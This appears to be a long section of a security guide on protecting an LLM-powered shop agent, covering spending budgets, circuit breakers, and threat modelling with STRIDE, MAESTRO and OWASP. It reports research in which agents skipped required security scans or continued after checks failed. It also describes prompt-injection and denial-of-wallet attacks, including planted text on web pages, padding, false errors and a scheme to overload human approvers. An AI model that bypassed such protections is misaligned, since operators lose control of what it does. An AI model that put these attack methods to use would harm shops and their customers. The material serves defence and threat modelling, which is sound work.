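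When an agent can start helper agents that start helpers of their own, a recursion limit restricts how many levels deep they can go but not how many there are at each level. If every agent starts five helpers and the host allows three levels below the first agent, one request can create 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If each agent takes 20 steps and costs $0.92, the run costs about $144. All the agents in a run should therefore share one budget.

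A deadline frees memory and connections when a tool hangs, but an agent can still spend a lot of money before the deadline. At the accounting agent's average rate, a ten-minute deadline would still have allowed more than $8,000 of charges. A deadline can also end a cheap run that is only waiting for a courier's slow website.

### A budget for the whole run

A money budget covers model calls, paid tools, helper agents and any model-based guardrails. The host can reserve and settle this budget the same way it does a customer's allowance. If the shop limits each run to 10 cents, a hostile tracking page can waste at most a third of the customer's 30-cent allowance in one run.

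The budget doesn't show whether the agent is spending money usefully. It may stop a legitimate run one call before the end, and a hostile page can make every run use the full budget. It also doesn't limit free actions, such as web requests, so the shop still needs limits on tool calls.

Many runs can still add up to a large bill, so Forcepoint recommends budgets for users and teams as well as API keys, as TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports.

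### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a run when the agent's behaviour suggests that something has gone wrong, often well before the run exhausts its budget. The host might stop a run if the agent makes the same call three times with the same result, gets the same error repeatedly, or suddenly starts dozens of searches.

In a Forcepoint simulation described by SC Media, a poisoned source kept returning new "related topics" for a research assistant to investigate. Without a call budget or recursion limit, the assistant made 500 tool calls and spent $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, it made one call and spent $0.02.

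The tool was simulated, and Forcepoint, a vendor, chose both the price of two cents a call and the 500-call cap that ended the unprotected run. The figures therefore show how the mechanism works but not what an attack would cost. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the wild. The comparison covers only calls and cost, and an assistant that stops after one lookup may not have answered its user's question.

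Circuit breakers can stop an agent that is only waiting, such as the shop agent when it keeps getting the same answer because a parcel hasn't left the depot. The host should handle that job with a scheduled check every few hours, which needs no model.

An attacker can also make a stuck run look productive by changing a few words in each tool result. The host should measure progress by changes it can verify, such as a new entry in the shop's refund records, rather than by tool output.

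### Bounded Autonomy

With a single budget for the whole run, one early step can use everything. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, give each part of a task its own budget. They assume that the attacker controls what tools return, including documents, records and error messages, but can't alter the host. For a refund on a broken teapot, their system would work roughly like this:

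1. The host loads a fixed graph of subtasks, such as finding the order, checking whether it qualifies and issuing the refund. The graph shows which subtasks depend on others, which tools each may use and how the host will check that it is complete. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones.
2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it a token budget once. The agent can't get a second budget by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
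3. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, which reserves and settles the tokens for each model call. The gateway also stops the subtask if it detects repeated errors, identical calls or no progress.
4. The host checks the shop's own records to see whether the subtask is complete. A tool result that says "refund completed" doesn't count. The next subtask receives a short set of facts instead of the whole conversation, so padding from one subtask doesn't add to the cost of the next.
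5. If a subtask runs out of budget or the gateway stops it, the host may try to recover it. Recovery uses a separate pool containing 10% of the run's tokens, and the whole run gets at most three attempts. The host never refills the pool.

The gateway also enforces fixed limits on each run. In the experiments, these were 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes.

Setting the budgets takes some care, because a run needs more credit than it finally spends. Suppose the shop agent answers a question in five steps on Sonnet 5.5 with caching. Before the fifth call, it has spent about 3.9 cents, and the host has to reserve another 4 cents in case the cache has expired and the reply is long. The run ends up costing about 4.8 cents, but a budget below 7.9 cents would have stopped it. In general:

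```
credit needed = the largest value, over all calls, of
                (tokens already spent + most the next call could use)
```

Chen and colleagues calculated a limit for subtasks using attack-free runs. They took the most demanding subtask from each training task, found a value near the top of that range, and added a margin based on how far other tasks had exceeded it. All subtasks in the same field, such as retail, start with the same limit, so easy subtasks get more than they need and an attacker can waste the difference. With the paper's settings, the method needs at least 19 training tasks with very few failures among them.

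### What it saved

The researchers tested the system on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests from simulated users. The 127 test tasks came mostly from airline, retail, telecom and banking settings. The comparison agent had the same task graph but no budgets, gateway, completion checks or recovery. These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its heaviest:

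| Condition | Tokens per task, comparison agent | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in tokens | Success, comparison agent | Success, Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | +0.2% | 76% | 76% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −76.9% | 3 points higher | 3 points lower |
| Four blocks of padding that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −22.5% | 57% | 43% |
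| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | −5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The system added almost no overhead when nobody attacked it. It saved the most against oversized results, but the comparison agent had no result-size limit, and a simple one might have achieved much of the same saving. The system could save little against the error attack, which raised the comparison agent's resource use by only about a fifth.

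A gap of three to five percentage points is only four to six tasks and may be due to chance. The 14-point loss under the padding attack is about 18 tasks, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The subtask budgets limited the cost of that attack, but the protected agent failed some tasks that the unprotected agent finished.

Results were similar with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Bounded Autonomy cut token use by about 74% under the largest oversized result, but it completed fewer tasks than the comparison agent under the heaviest version of each of the three attacks, including the false errors.

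The 22.5% saving is in tokens, and the saving in money could be much smaller because padding that stays in the context is cheap to reread from the cache.

### Recovering after the budget runs out

Chen and colleagues also turned recovery off to see how the budgets performed alone. They averaged task success over all strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery |
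|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the context | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

Without recovery, the budgets limited the operator's bill by abandoning most tasks. The comparison agent, which had no budgets, still completed 57% of its tasks under the heaviest padding attack. Strict budgets alone therefore have the same drawback as a hard daily cap, because an attacker can use them to cause an outage.

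Recovery helps because the host builds a fresh context from verified facts, leaving out the suspect results, instead of just giving the agent more tokens. The host also checks what the interrupted action did. If the payment provider had already sent the refund when the run stopped, the host records it and doesn't send it again. If the host can't establish what happened, it doesn't retry.

The host recovered 77% of interrupted subtasks under the padding attack, 81% under oversized results and 59% under false errors. Recovery used 19% to 39% of its pool, which is less than 4% of the tokens allowed for the run.

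These attacks were easier to recover from than a persistent attack would be. The researchers inserted at most one oversized result per task, so the agent probably received a normal result when it tried again. A hostile courier page would be just as long on the second and third attempts. The host would use up its attempts and stop, unless it could get the information from another source or limit the size of the result.

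The approach also requires someone to write the graph and a completion test for each kind of task. This is practical for the shop's public chat, where most requests involve orders, refunds and deliveries, but it would be much harder for a staff assistant that handles unpredictable requests.

### Cheaper answers and failed checks

An agent that can't finish its task may still be able to help the customer. The host can set aside enough money for a final reply and, once the rest is spent, ask the model to answer without more tool calls. The reply might say that the order shipped on Tuesday but the courier's page is unavailable. The host could also pass the conversation to a clerk, with a list of the actions it has verified.

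Switching to a cheaper model partway through a run saves less than it appears to. A cached copy of the context works only with the model that created it, and new input on Haiku 5.5 costs the same as cached input on Sonnet 5.5. The host therefore saves nothing on the first reading of a long conversation, and above 100,000 tokens it pays five times as much. Choosing a small model at the start is usually better for simple questions.

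The host also needs a rule for when one of its own checks breaks. It can fail closed (refuse the action) or fail open (let it proceed). Churchill says the accounting agent failed open because it kept going after its formatting tool failed. But the agent was retrying a failed job, not skipping a check, and a limit on retries would have stopped it.

Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. If the database that holds customers' allowances goes down, failing closed shuts the chat, while failing open lets an attacker spend freely for as long as he can keep it down. The shop could compromise by letting each server spend a small fixed amount, perhaps $2, until the database returns. Refunds should fail closed, because a customer can wait a day for her money more easily than the shop can recover a false payment.

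The same choice arises when a guardrail that is itself a model times out. If the host fails open, an attacker can get past the guardrail by planting text that slows it down.

### Security checks lost during recovery

The agent itself may also skip a check. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to protect data before acting on it, such as by scanning a file before uploading it. They made the scanning service fail and recorded whether the agent uploaded the file anyway. They ran similar tests on agents that had to back up a file before changing it or confirm access before querying a database.

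The attacker in this scenario only has to make the protective service unavailable for a while, without planting any instructions. For instance, if the scanner has one request limit for the whole company, he could use up the quota from another application. The upload tool would still work, and the agent would still try to finish its task.

In a test of seven models on 12 kinds of task, the agent dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs after the protective service was made to fail, and in 9 of 247 runs after faults were injected at random. It still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so an operator that measures only completed tasks would have noticed nothing wrong in those 39.

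Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs without any fault. Some models were unreliable from the start. In a second experiment, agents continued without protection in 68 runs even after a verification tool correctly reported that the check had failed.

Ma and colleagues then built a system called ARGUS, which attaches each security requirement to the action it protects. An agent uploading a file may use a different scanner if the first fails, but the host blocks every upload tool until a valid scan exists for the file's current contents. The host checks again immediately before the upload, because the file or the user's permission may have changed since the agent made its plan.

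They compared three versions of the host in 864 runs. One had no enforcement, one blocked unsafe actions, and one also told the agent which requirements were missing and how it could meet them. All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement. That is what anyone would expect if every action really passes through the check, so the more informative result is how many tasks the agents finished safely when the protective service failed:

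| Model | Blocking only | Blocking with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

Guidance helped Qwen Plus less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly all its tasks with blocking alone. The host accepted only 23 complete recovery plans in the whole experiment, so most of the benefit came from clear feedback after a refusal rather than from checking plans in advance.

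Suppose the shop requires a fraud check before the refund tool pays, and the fraud service times out. The agent might then offer store credit through another tool that doesn't require the check. The host should require the check for every way of giving a customer money or credit, and tell the agent that it can either wait or send the case to a clerk.

A resumed run should also check permissions again. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 operations in which the user's authority had expired, changed or could no longer be confirmed while the agent was recovering. A version of ARGUS that relied on the original authorisation allowed all 112, while a version that rechecked authorisation rejected them all.

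## What does a conventional threat model find in an agent, and what does it miss?

A conventional threat model finds most of the weaknesses that an agent shares with other web applications. It tends to miss harm caused by text the agent reads, by a series of permitted actions, by honest mistakes, or by use that costs too much. Analysts can find much of this harm by diagramming the system differently, but they are unlikely to do that unless they already know what to look for.

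### Four questions and a diagram

Adam Shostack, a consultant who used to run threat modelling at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions, which he explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024):

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

He chose "working on" instead of "building" so that a team examines what it is changing now. If the shop were adding its refund tool this month, it would examine the tool and whatever connects to it, without reopening every old decision about its website. The third question allows answers other than a fix, such as dropping a feature or accepting a risk.

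Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. It shows external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows between them. Security teams also mark the trust boundaries on it.

In the shop agent's diagram, the customer, the people who send emails, the courier's website and the model provider are external entities. The host, the web fetcher and the refund tool are processes, and the order database is a data store. The model is also a process, but it runs on the provider's machines, so many teams would draw the two as one outside box. The main trust boundaries are:

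- between the customer and the host
- between the host and the model provider, which receives customers' data and returns text that the host turns into tool calls
- between the internet and the parts of the shop that fetch pages and receive email
- around the order database and the refund tool, which can reach data and money that customers can't reach directly

*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives rules for checking a diagram, including that every data store needs a writer and a reader. Applying this rule to the shop's stored chat transcripts adds the returns clerk, who reads them, to the diagram. The analyst can then ask whether a script in a transcript could run in her browser.

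### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist for the second question. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it on 1 April 1999 in *The threats to our products*, an article in an internal Microsoft journal. The public couldn't read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*. Each letter names a type of threat, and Hernan and colleagues match each type to the security property it breaks. Here is one example of each for the shop agent:

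| Threat | Property it breaks | Example in the shop | Classical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A visitor tells the agent that he is another customer | The host takes the customer's identity from the login session |
| Tampering | Integrity | A visitor sends SQL in place of an order number to change a record | Parameterised query |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A clerk denies having approved a false refund | A log that neither clerks nor the agent can edit |
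| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer asks about an order that isn't hers | Ownership check in the query |
| Denial of service | Availability | A script opens thousands of chats at once | Limits on each account and on calls in progress |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A visitor has someone else's order refunded to his own card | A refund tool that checks ownership and takes the card from the database |

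Microsoft's teams varied the STRIDE checks by type of element. In the version that Hernan and colleagues describe, called STRIDE per element, analysts check external entities for spoofing and repudiation. They check data flows and stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and only processes for all six threats. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, explains that this pattern came from flaws Microsoft had already seen, and he makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it.

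A reviewer could find every threat in the table without knowing anything about language models, and for some agents a conventional threat model is nearly enough. In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, the security consultancy Bishop Fox describes an AI travel agent that only looks up approved vendors and employees' profiles in an internal database. Replacing this agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. Bishop Fox adds another framework only when the agent deals with outside vendors and acts more independently.

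STRIDE can also help find flaws in the code that runs an agent. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew a data-flow diagram of the personal assistant OpenClaw. At each of its three main trust boundaries, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between them. They treated untrusted text that enters the model's instructions as one kind of tampering, and untrusted data that steers a tool as another.

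They turned the results into rules for two programs that scan source code, using 229 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities as examples. After finishing the rules, they collected 217 vulnerabilities and tested the rules on them. One scanner's detection rate rose from 21.7% with its standard rules to 66.8%, and the other's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

Some of that gain probably came from studying the same project's earlier flaws. On live code, the rules raised many alerts that people had to sort by hand. The researchers left out repudiation, most denial of service, and any failure that depends on the model's judgement.

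### Text that acts as instructions

STRIDE included the idea of data acting as a command from the beginning. Under elevation of privilege, Kohnfelder and Garg list "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process". They had in mind attacks like buffer overruns, in which oversized input spills into a program's memory and the computer runs it. Prompt injection is similar, but the input is a sentence instead of machine code.

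An analyst can still miss this threat because of where threat models usually place trust boundaries. The courier's page crosses a boundary when the web fetcher downloads it. The analyst asks whether anyone could alter the page in transit, and notes that the connection is encrypted. But encryption doesn't help if the attacker wrote the page. The fetcher then passes the page to the host. Both belong to the shop, so the page crosses no other boundary before it enters the context.

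*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) models a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries and assumes that flows inside each one are secure. It still covers prompt injection, but it also draws on separate catalogues of attacks on AI systems.

For prompt injection, the boundary that matters is inside the context. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls the code that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary". Shostack made a related point in 2008 when he wrote that checked data is trusted only "for some set of purposes". For example, a courier's page may be safe to show to a customer but unsafe to give to an agent that can issue refunds.

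### Trust that changes and actions that combine

A data-flow diagram normally gives each element one level of trust, but an agent becomes less trustworthy during a run once it reads a stranger's text, such as a courier's page. The diagram doesn't show this change, so an analyst who approved the flow from the host to the refund tool may have relied on an assumption that is no longer true. Bishop Fox argues that AI breaks "the idea that systems have fixed roles", but not STRIDE itself.

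STRIDE per element can also miss harm that requires several elements acting together. An analyst may approve the order lookup and the web fetcher separately, although planted text could lead the agent to get a customer's address with the first and send it to an attacker with the second.

Hernan and colleagues acknowledged this limit for ordinary software. They could not show that components that each resist a threat still resist it when combined, and they wrote that threats often appear only when systems are joined. The problem is worse in agents because the model chooses which components to combine while it runs.

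Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. The shop agent's four abilities form 12 ordered pairs, and 20 tools would form 380, not counting longer chains. Shostack also warns that as teams analyse larger systems, they can act on a smaller share of what they find.

### Mistakes, chance and money

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm a system. They also counted very long loops as denial of service, so their checklist would have covered the accounting agent that made 15,000 calls. But analysts who try to think like an attacker can easily overlook accidents.

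Some accidents don't fit any of STRIDE's six categories. Bishop Fox gives the example of an agent that is told to buy the cheapest flight on 20 January and buys one for a later year because it costs less. In the shop, a customer who has ordered two teapots might ask for a refund on "the teapot", and the agent might refund the wrong one. Every control in the table would still work, because she is logged in, both orders are hers, and the money goes back to the card she paid with. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has proposed adding "Misunderstanding" to STRIDE to cover cases like this.

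Variation between identical runs makes it harder to answer the fourth question, whether the team did a good job. If a parameterised query blocks a piece of SQL once, it will block the same SQL every time. A model might ignore a planted instruction in 999 runs and follow it in the next, so passing one test shows little. The team needs to run the test many times, record how often the model fails, and test again when the model changes.

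If the shop handles 3,000 chats a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 chats will happen about twice a week. Microsoft therefore suggests giving priority to the most severe failures, however rare, instead of ranking risks by impact times likelihood. It suggests using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

A STRIDE analysis can easily miss the loss of money because its denial-of-service category concerns availability, and a denial-of-wallet attack can leave the chat running normally. The category has room for wasted money, since Kohnfelder and Garg included the waste of printer paper. But the diagram shows software and data, so the shop's bank balance doesn't appear on it. An analyst who starts by listing what the shop wants to protect is more likely to include the balance. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists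 "Token Wasting" in its STRIDE analysis and gives it a higher severity score there than in its general catalogue because the attacker needs no special privileges. An attacker needs none to use the shop's public chat either.

### Would a better diagram find all of this?

Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B* that data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models and that STRIDE applies to the whole system, although he adds that STRIDE may not cover threats unique to LLMs. *ASTRIDE* (2025) describes STRIDE as poorly equipped for agents and extends it with threats specific to AI.

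Shostack is right that the standard symbols are enough. The shop could make four changes to its diagram:

- **Draw the context as a data store.** The rule about writers then forces the analyst to list everyone who can put text there, including anyone who can email the shop or edit the courier's page. Checking the store for tampering reveals prompt injection.
- **Draw the model as a process.** As part of an outside box, it gets checked only for spoofing and repudiation. As a process it gets all six checks, including whether someone could use it to gain privileges he lacks.
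- **Draw the agent twice, before and after it reads outside text.** In the second drawing, the agent sits outside the shop's trust boundary, so every tool call crosses that boundary. The analyst then has to consider what a stranger could do with each tool and with everything already in the context. This exposes the address leak without a list of every pair of tools.
- **Draw the shop's balance with the model provider as a data store.** The analyst then has to ask who can empty it.

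The diagram can't show how often a model will fail, or that the agent may refund the wrong teapot. Shostack worded his second question broadly to encourage a wider range of answers, so it covers such failures. For each tool, the team can ask what would happen if the agent used it on the wrong order, used it twice, or used it without being asked.

Someone who already knows about prompt injection and denial of wallet can easily suggest these changes. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested what analysts find when they follow a published method. They applied three methods designed for AI systems to equivalent diagrams of a company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports.

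The STRIDE-based method did not identify prompt injection in any of the four AI-assisted processes examined, while the other two methods identified it in all four. All three identified denial of service in the PDF processing and the report writing, but none identified excessive agency, which means giving a model more freedom to act than it needs.

Because the diagrams were equivalent, the methods probably differed on prompt injection because they supplied different lists of threats. However, the study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves matched the findings to OWASP's categories. One of the seven company developers who read the results called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", so an ordinary team might well not have thought of it.

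*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) provides similar evidence. The researchers applied STRIDE to five parts of an MCP system, including the model. For the model, they used OWASP's list for LLM applications to identify threats and STRIDE to label them.

Analysts using STRIDE miss threats in ordinary software too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, which tested STRIDE with 57 computer science students. The study found that STRIDE was fairly slow and that analysts tended to overlook threats. The shop should therefore go through a separate list of LLM-specific threats after applying STRIDE to the redrawn diagram.

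## What do threat-modelling guides for AI add?

AI-specific guides mainly add lists of threats that analysts might not think of, such as poisoned memory and attacks on the agent's budget. Some also divide the system into parts or put the threats in order. An analyst who already knows the threats could find most of them with STRIDE and a redrawn diagram, so the guides probably help most in teams new to agents.

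The guides fall into three kinds. A method is a procedure for examining a system, a catalogue lists things that can go wrong, and a ranking orders those things by importance. A team with only a method may look in the right place and not recognise the problem. If it has only a ranking, it may check ten items without noticing that its own worst problem isn't listed.

### A method: MAESTRO

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers, which IriusRisk, a threat-modelling vendor, also describes. In the shop they would look roughly like this:

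| Layer | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | The model that the shop rents |
| Data operations | Orders, emails and chat transcripts |
| Agent frameworks | The host and its loop |
| Deployment infrastructure | Servers and network |
| Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alarms |
| Security and compliance | Access rules and audits, which cut across all the other layers |
| Agent ecosystem | Customers, couriers' tool servers and other agents |

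An analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that pass from one layer to another. Suppose a second model grades a sample of the day's conversations every night to test the shop's agent. A customer's email in that sample could contain text that makes the grader score a false refund as excellent service. The team would probably leave the grader off a diagram of the chat because customers never interact with it directly, but they would be prompted to check it when they reviewed the evaluation layer.

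IriusRisk argues that STRIDE and similar methods remain useful but miss data poisoning, model extraction, and collusion between agents. Some of this matters little to the shop, which rents its model and runs one agent. The foundation-model layer would still serve as a reminder for the team to repeat its tests when the provider changes the model.

Dividing the system into layers doesn't settle how much to trust the agent. The consultancy Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and that it may be a trusted insider for one process and a possible attacker for another. It expects teams to use STRIDE and MAESTRO together and to treat an agent as a potential insider threat. The shop would then ask the same questions about its agent as about a new temporary clerk, such as how much it could steal in a day before anyone noticed.

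MAESTRO also lists threats for each layer, so it is partly a catalogue, but its main contribution is the procedure. *Overview*, a page from a public reference for the method, presents MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's list of agentic threats.

### Catalogues of threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) describes 15 threats to agents and suggests defences. In one of them, an attacker deliberately overwhelms the people who approve an agent's actions. He could open 300 chats and claim £51 in each, just over the shop's £50 threshold, so that every claim goes to the clerk. If he then adds the one false claim he wants paid, she might approve it without much thought. A STRIDE analyst would probably record the clerk as a control, and might not ask whether an attacker could overload her like a server. The shop can limit how many open claims each customer may have, and set an alarm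 for a sudden jump in the queue.

Memory is another common topic in these catalogues. If the shop draws the agent's notes as a data store, STRIDE's checklist leads the analyst to consider tampering. Augment Code, a maker of AI coding tools, therefore overstates the gap when it argues that STRIDE has no category for threats that persist through an agent's memory. But STRIDE doesn't prompt the analyst to ask how long a false note would last or how many later customers it would affect.

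MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. Prompt injection is one technique, with its own identifier, and ATLAS also includes case studies. The stages help the shop spot activity that comes before an attack. For example, someone might spend a week asking the agent what tools it has and when it refers a refund to staff. Each message is harmless and fits no STRIDE category, but together they look like preparation. ATLAS is therefore most useful to whoever writes the shop's alarms.

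The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen, and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also defines terms such as "poisoning" so that researchers can use them consistently. The life stages are the useful part for the shop. If the shop later trains a small model on its old chat transcripts to save money, anyone who used the chat could have planted malicious text in the training data. A STRIDE pass on the running service wouldn't catch this, because the attack happened months earlier through a feature that worked as designed.

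### Guidance from Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft's advice to treat the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary is closer to a method. Suppose a developer adds each customer's display name to the context so that the agent can greet them. Customers choose their own display names, so one of them could enter an instruction to the agent as a name. A reviewer who read the prompt-building code line by line would find this opening, which a review of only messages, emails and web pages would miss.

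AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025) sorts agents into four levels by how much they can do without a person, from agents that can't change anything to agents that start work by themselves. The shop agent fits more than one level. In the chat it waits for a customer, but an incoming email can start a run when no customer is present and no clerk is watching. Someone who can't log in to the chat can therefore still start a run by email. The shop might let email runs look up orders but not issue refunds.

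Both companies sell the services that their guidance discusses, although neither of these points depends on buying anything.

### Two OWASP rankings

OWASP publishes two Top 10 lists that cover agents. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, and the Top 10 for LLM Applications reached its current edition in August 2026. OWASP intends the LLM list for a model that works as one component of an application, and the agentic list for a model that acts, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by a security vendor, suggests three questions for deciding which list applies to a component:

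- Can it call tools or other systems?
- Does it keep anything between sessions?
- What can it write to, and what depends on that?

The shop agent can issue refunds and send emails, so its team needs the agentic list. The team also needs the LLM list, since a model inside an application keeps all its weaknesses when it has tools.

The agentic list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. Tool misuse means harm done with a tool the agent is allowed to use. For example, the host lets the shop agent send email only to the address on a customer's account. An attacker who planted text on a courier's page could make the agent send one customer 400 delivery updates. Every message would pass the host's check, but the customer would be annoyed and mail providers might start treating the shop's messages as spam. The team could find this problem by asking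 what would happen if the agent used each tool far too often.

### How OWASP built the 2026 list

Earlier editions of the LLM list rested on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP (2026) says it tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents, though its announcement gives no weights or totals. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail, and OWASP excluded the other 14%. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter.

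OWASP's project leaders told ReversingLabs that they kept most of the weight on the practitioners' vote because one noisy year of data could otherwise override it. They considered a quarter of the weight for the data enough to change a risk's ranking when opinion and evidence differed widely.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
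| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agreed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreed |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Rose because of the vote, according to Mend.io |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | |
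| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | |

If Mend.io is right, unbounded consumption's rise of four places shows that practitioners worry more about attacks that drain budgets, not necessarily that such attacks are spreading. The rewritten entry is more informative than the change in rank. According to Invicti, OWASP now recommends token-based limits, spending caps and circuit breakers.

Improper output handling fell furthest, but OWASP broadened the entry. It now includes terminals that act on hidden control codes and pages that automatically load outside content, which is how EchoLeak got data out. Advait Patel, who runs another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent.

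The renamed entry on hidden context covers everything in the context that the user can't see, including tool descriptions and rules. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. If the shop's instructions mention the £50 threshold, a visitor who gets the agent to reveal them learns to claim £49. The threshold still limits each loss, but the shop also needs the yearly limit per customer.

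### What the ranking can and can't show

The incident record is a useful check on practitioners' opinions. The best example is misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom even though it ranked near the top by recorded incidents. Invicti explains that a model's wrong answer used to stay in a chat window but can now lead to a tool call. For example, an assistant that hallucinates a security flaw might file an urgent ticket and take up three hours of an engineer's time. Security practitioners tend to think about attackers, so they may underrate failures like this that happen without an attack.

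Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The record can't support that, because it counts incidents, not losses. A thousand wrong answers may cost less than one stolen customer database. OWASP could also have got a different order with a different mix of sources, since a database of AI harms presumably contains many reports of false answers, while vulnerability databases list flaws in code.

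Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if incidents alone had decided the ranking. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean examples reach public databases. Invicti goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences work. But the count would also be low if attackers rarely used injection, or if companies fixed it on their own servers without publishing anything.

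It could also come from how cases are sorted into categories. EchoLeak began with a planted instruction and leaked confidential data through an image link, so a classifier could reasonably file it under prompt injection, information disclosure or output handling. Shifat and colleagues labelled advisories under OWASP's own headings, and prompt injection came third. Their sample was small and came from one source, but it shows how much a risk's rank depends on who counts and what they count.

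The public competition described earlier, in which no leading model resisted every attack, gives a reason to keep injection high on the list anyway.

The weights raise a further puzzle. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's positions:

```
score = 0.75 × position in the vote + 0.25 × position by incidents
```

Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so with weights of three-quarters for the vote and a quarter for incidents, it would score at best 0.75 + 2.75 = 3.5. If information disclosure was second on both counts, it would score 2 and take first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than positions, perhaps each risk's share of the vote, or else overruled the arithmetic because of the defence effect, in which case the top position would rest on judgement alone. Under the same formula, a risk that was ninth in the vote and second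 by incidents would score 7.25, so the incident data could raise it by about two places.

The practitioners' vote and the incident record aren't independent sources, because practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in the databases. Agreement between the two is the usual argument for the rise of excessive agency, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that they agree most clearly on excessive agency.

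To tell whether agents are becoming more dangerous, OWASP would also need to know how many there are, because incidents can rise while the risk falls. Suppose 100 shops ran agents last year and 10 had an incident, while this year 1,000 shops run them and 50 have one. Incidents have multiplied by five, but each shop's risk has halved, from 10% to 5%.

Denial-of-wallet attacks are probably undercounted. A company that pays a surprise bill has little reason to disclose it, and vulnerability databases record flaws in products, not attacks on one customer's account.

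The word "incident" can also be used broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset with 7,725 entries in June, includes research demonstrations and published vulnerabilities as well as real attacks. It also has an entry for each test in two popular scanning tools. The similar total doesn't show that OWASP used this dataset, but anyone who builds a ranking from such data needs to separate real attacks from those that researchers have only shown to be possible.

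Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show the shop which risks to fix first, because it ranks them across thousands of different applications and leaves out how much work each one takes to fix. Improper output handling is last on the list, but adding a sanitiser and a content security policy to the chat page might take an afternoon, so the shop should probably do that first.

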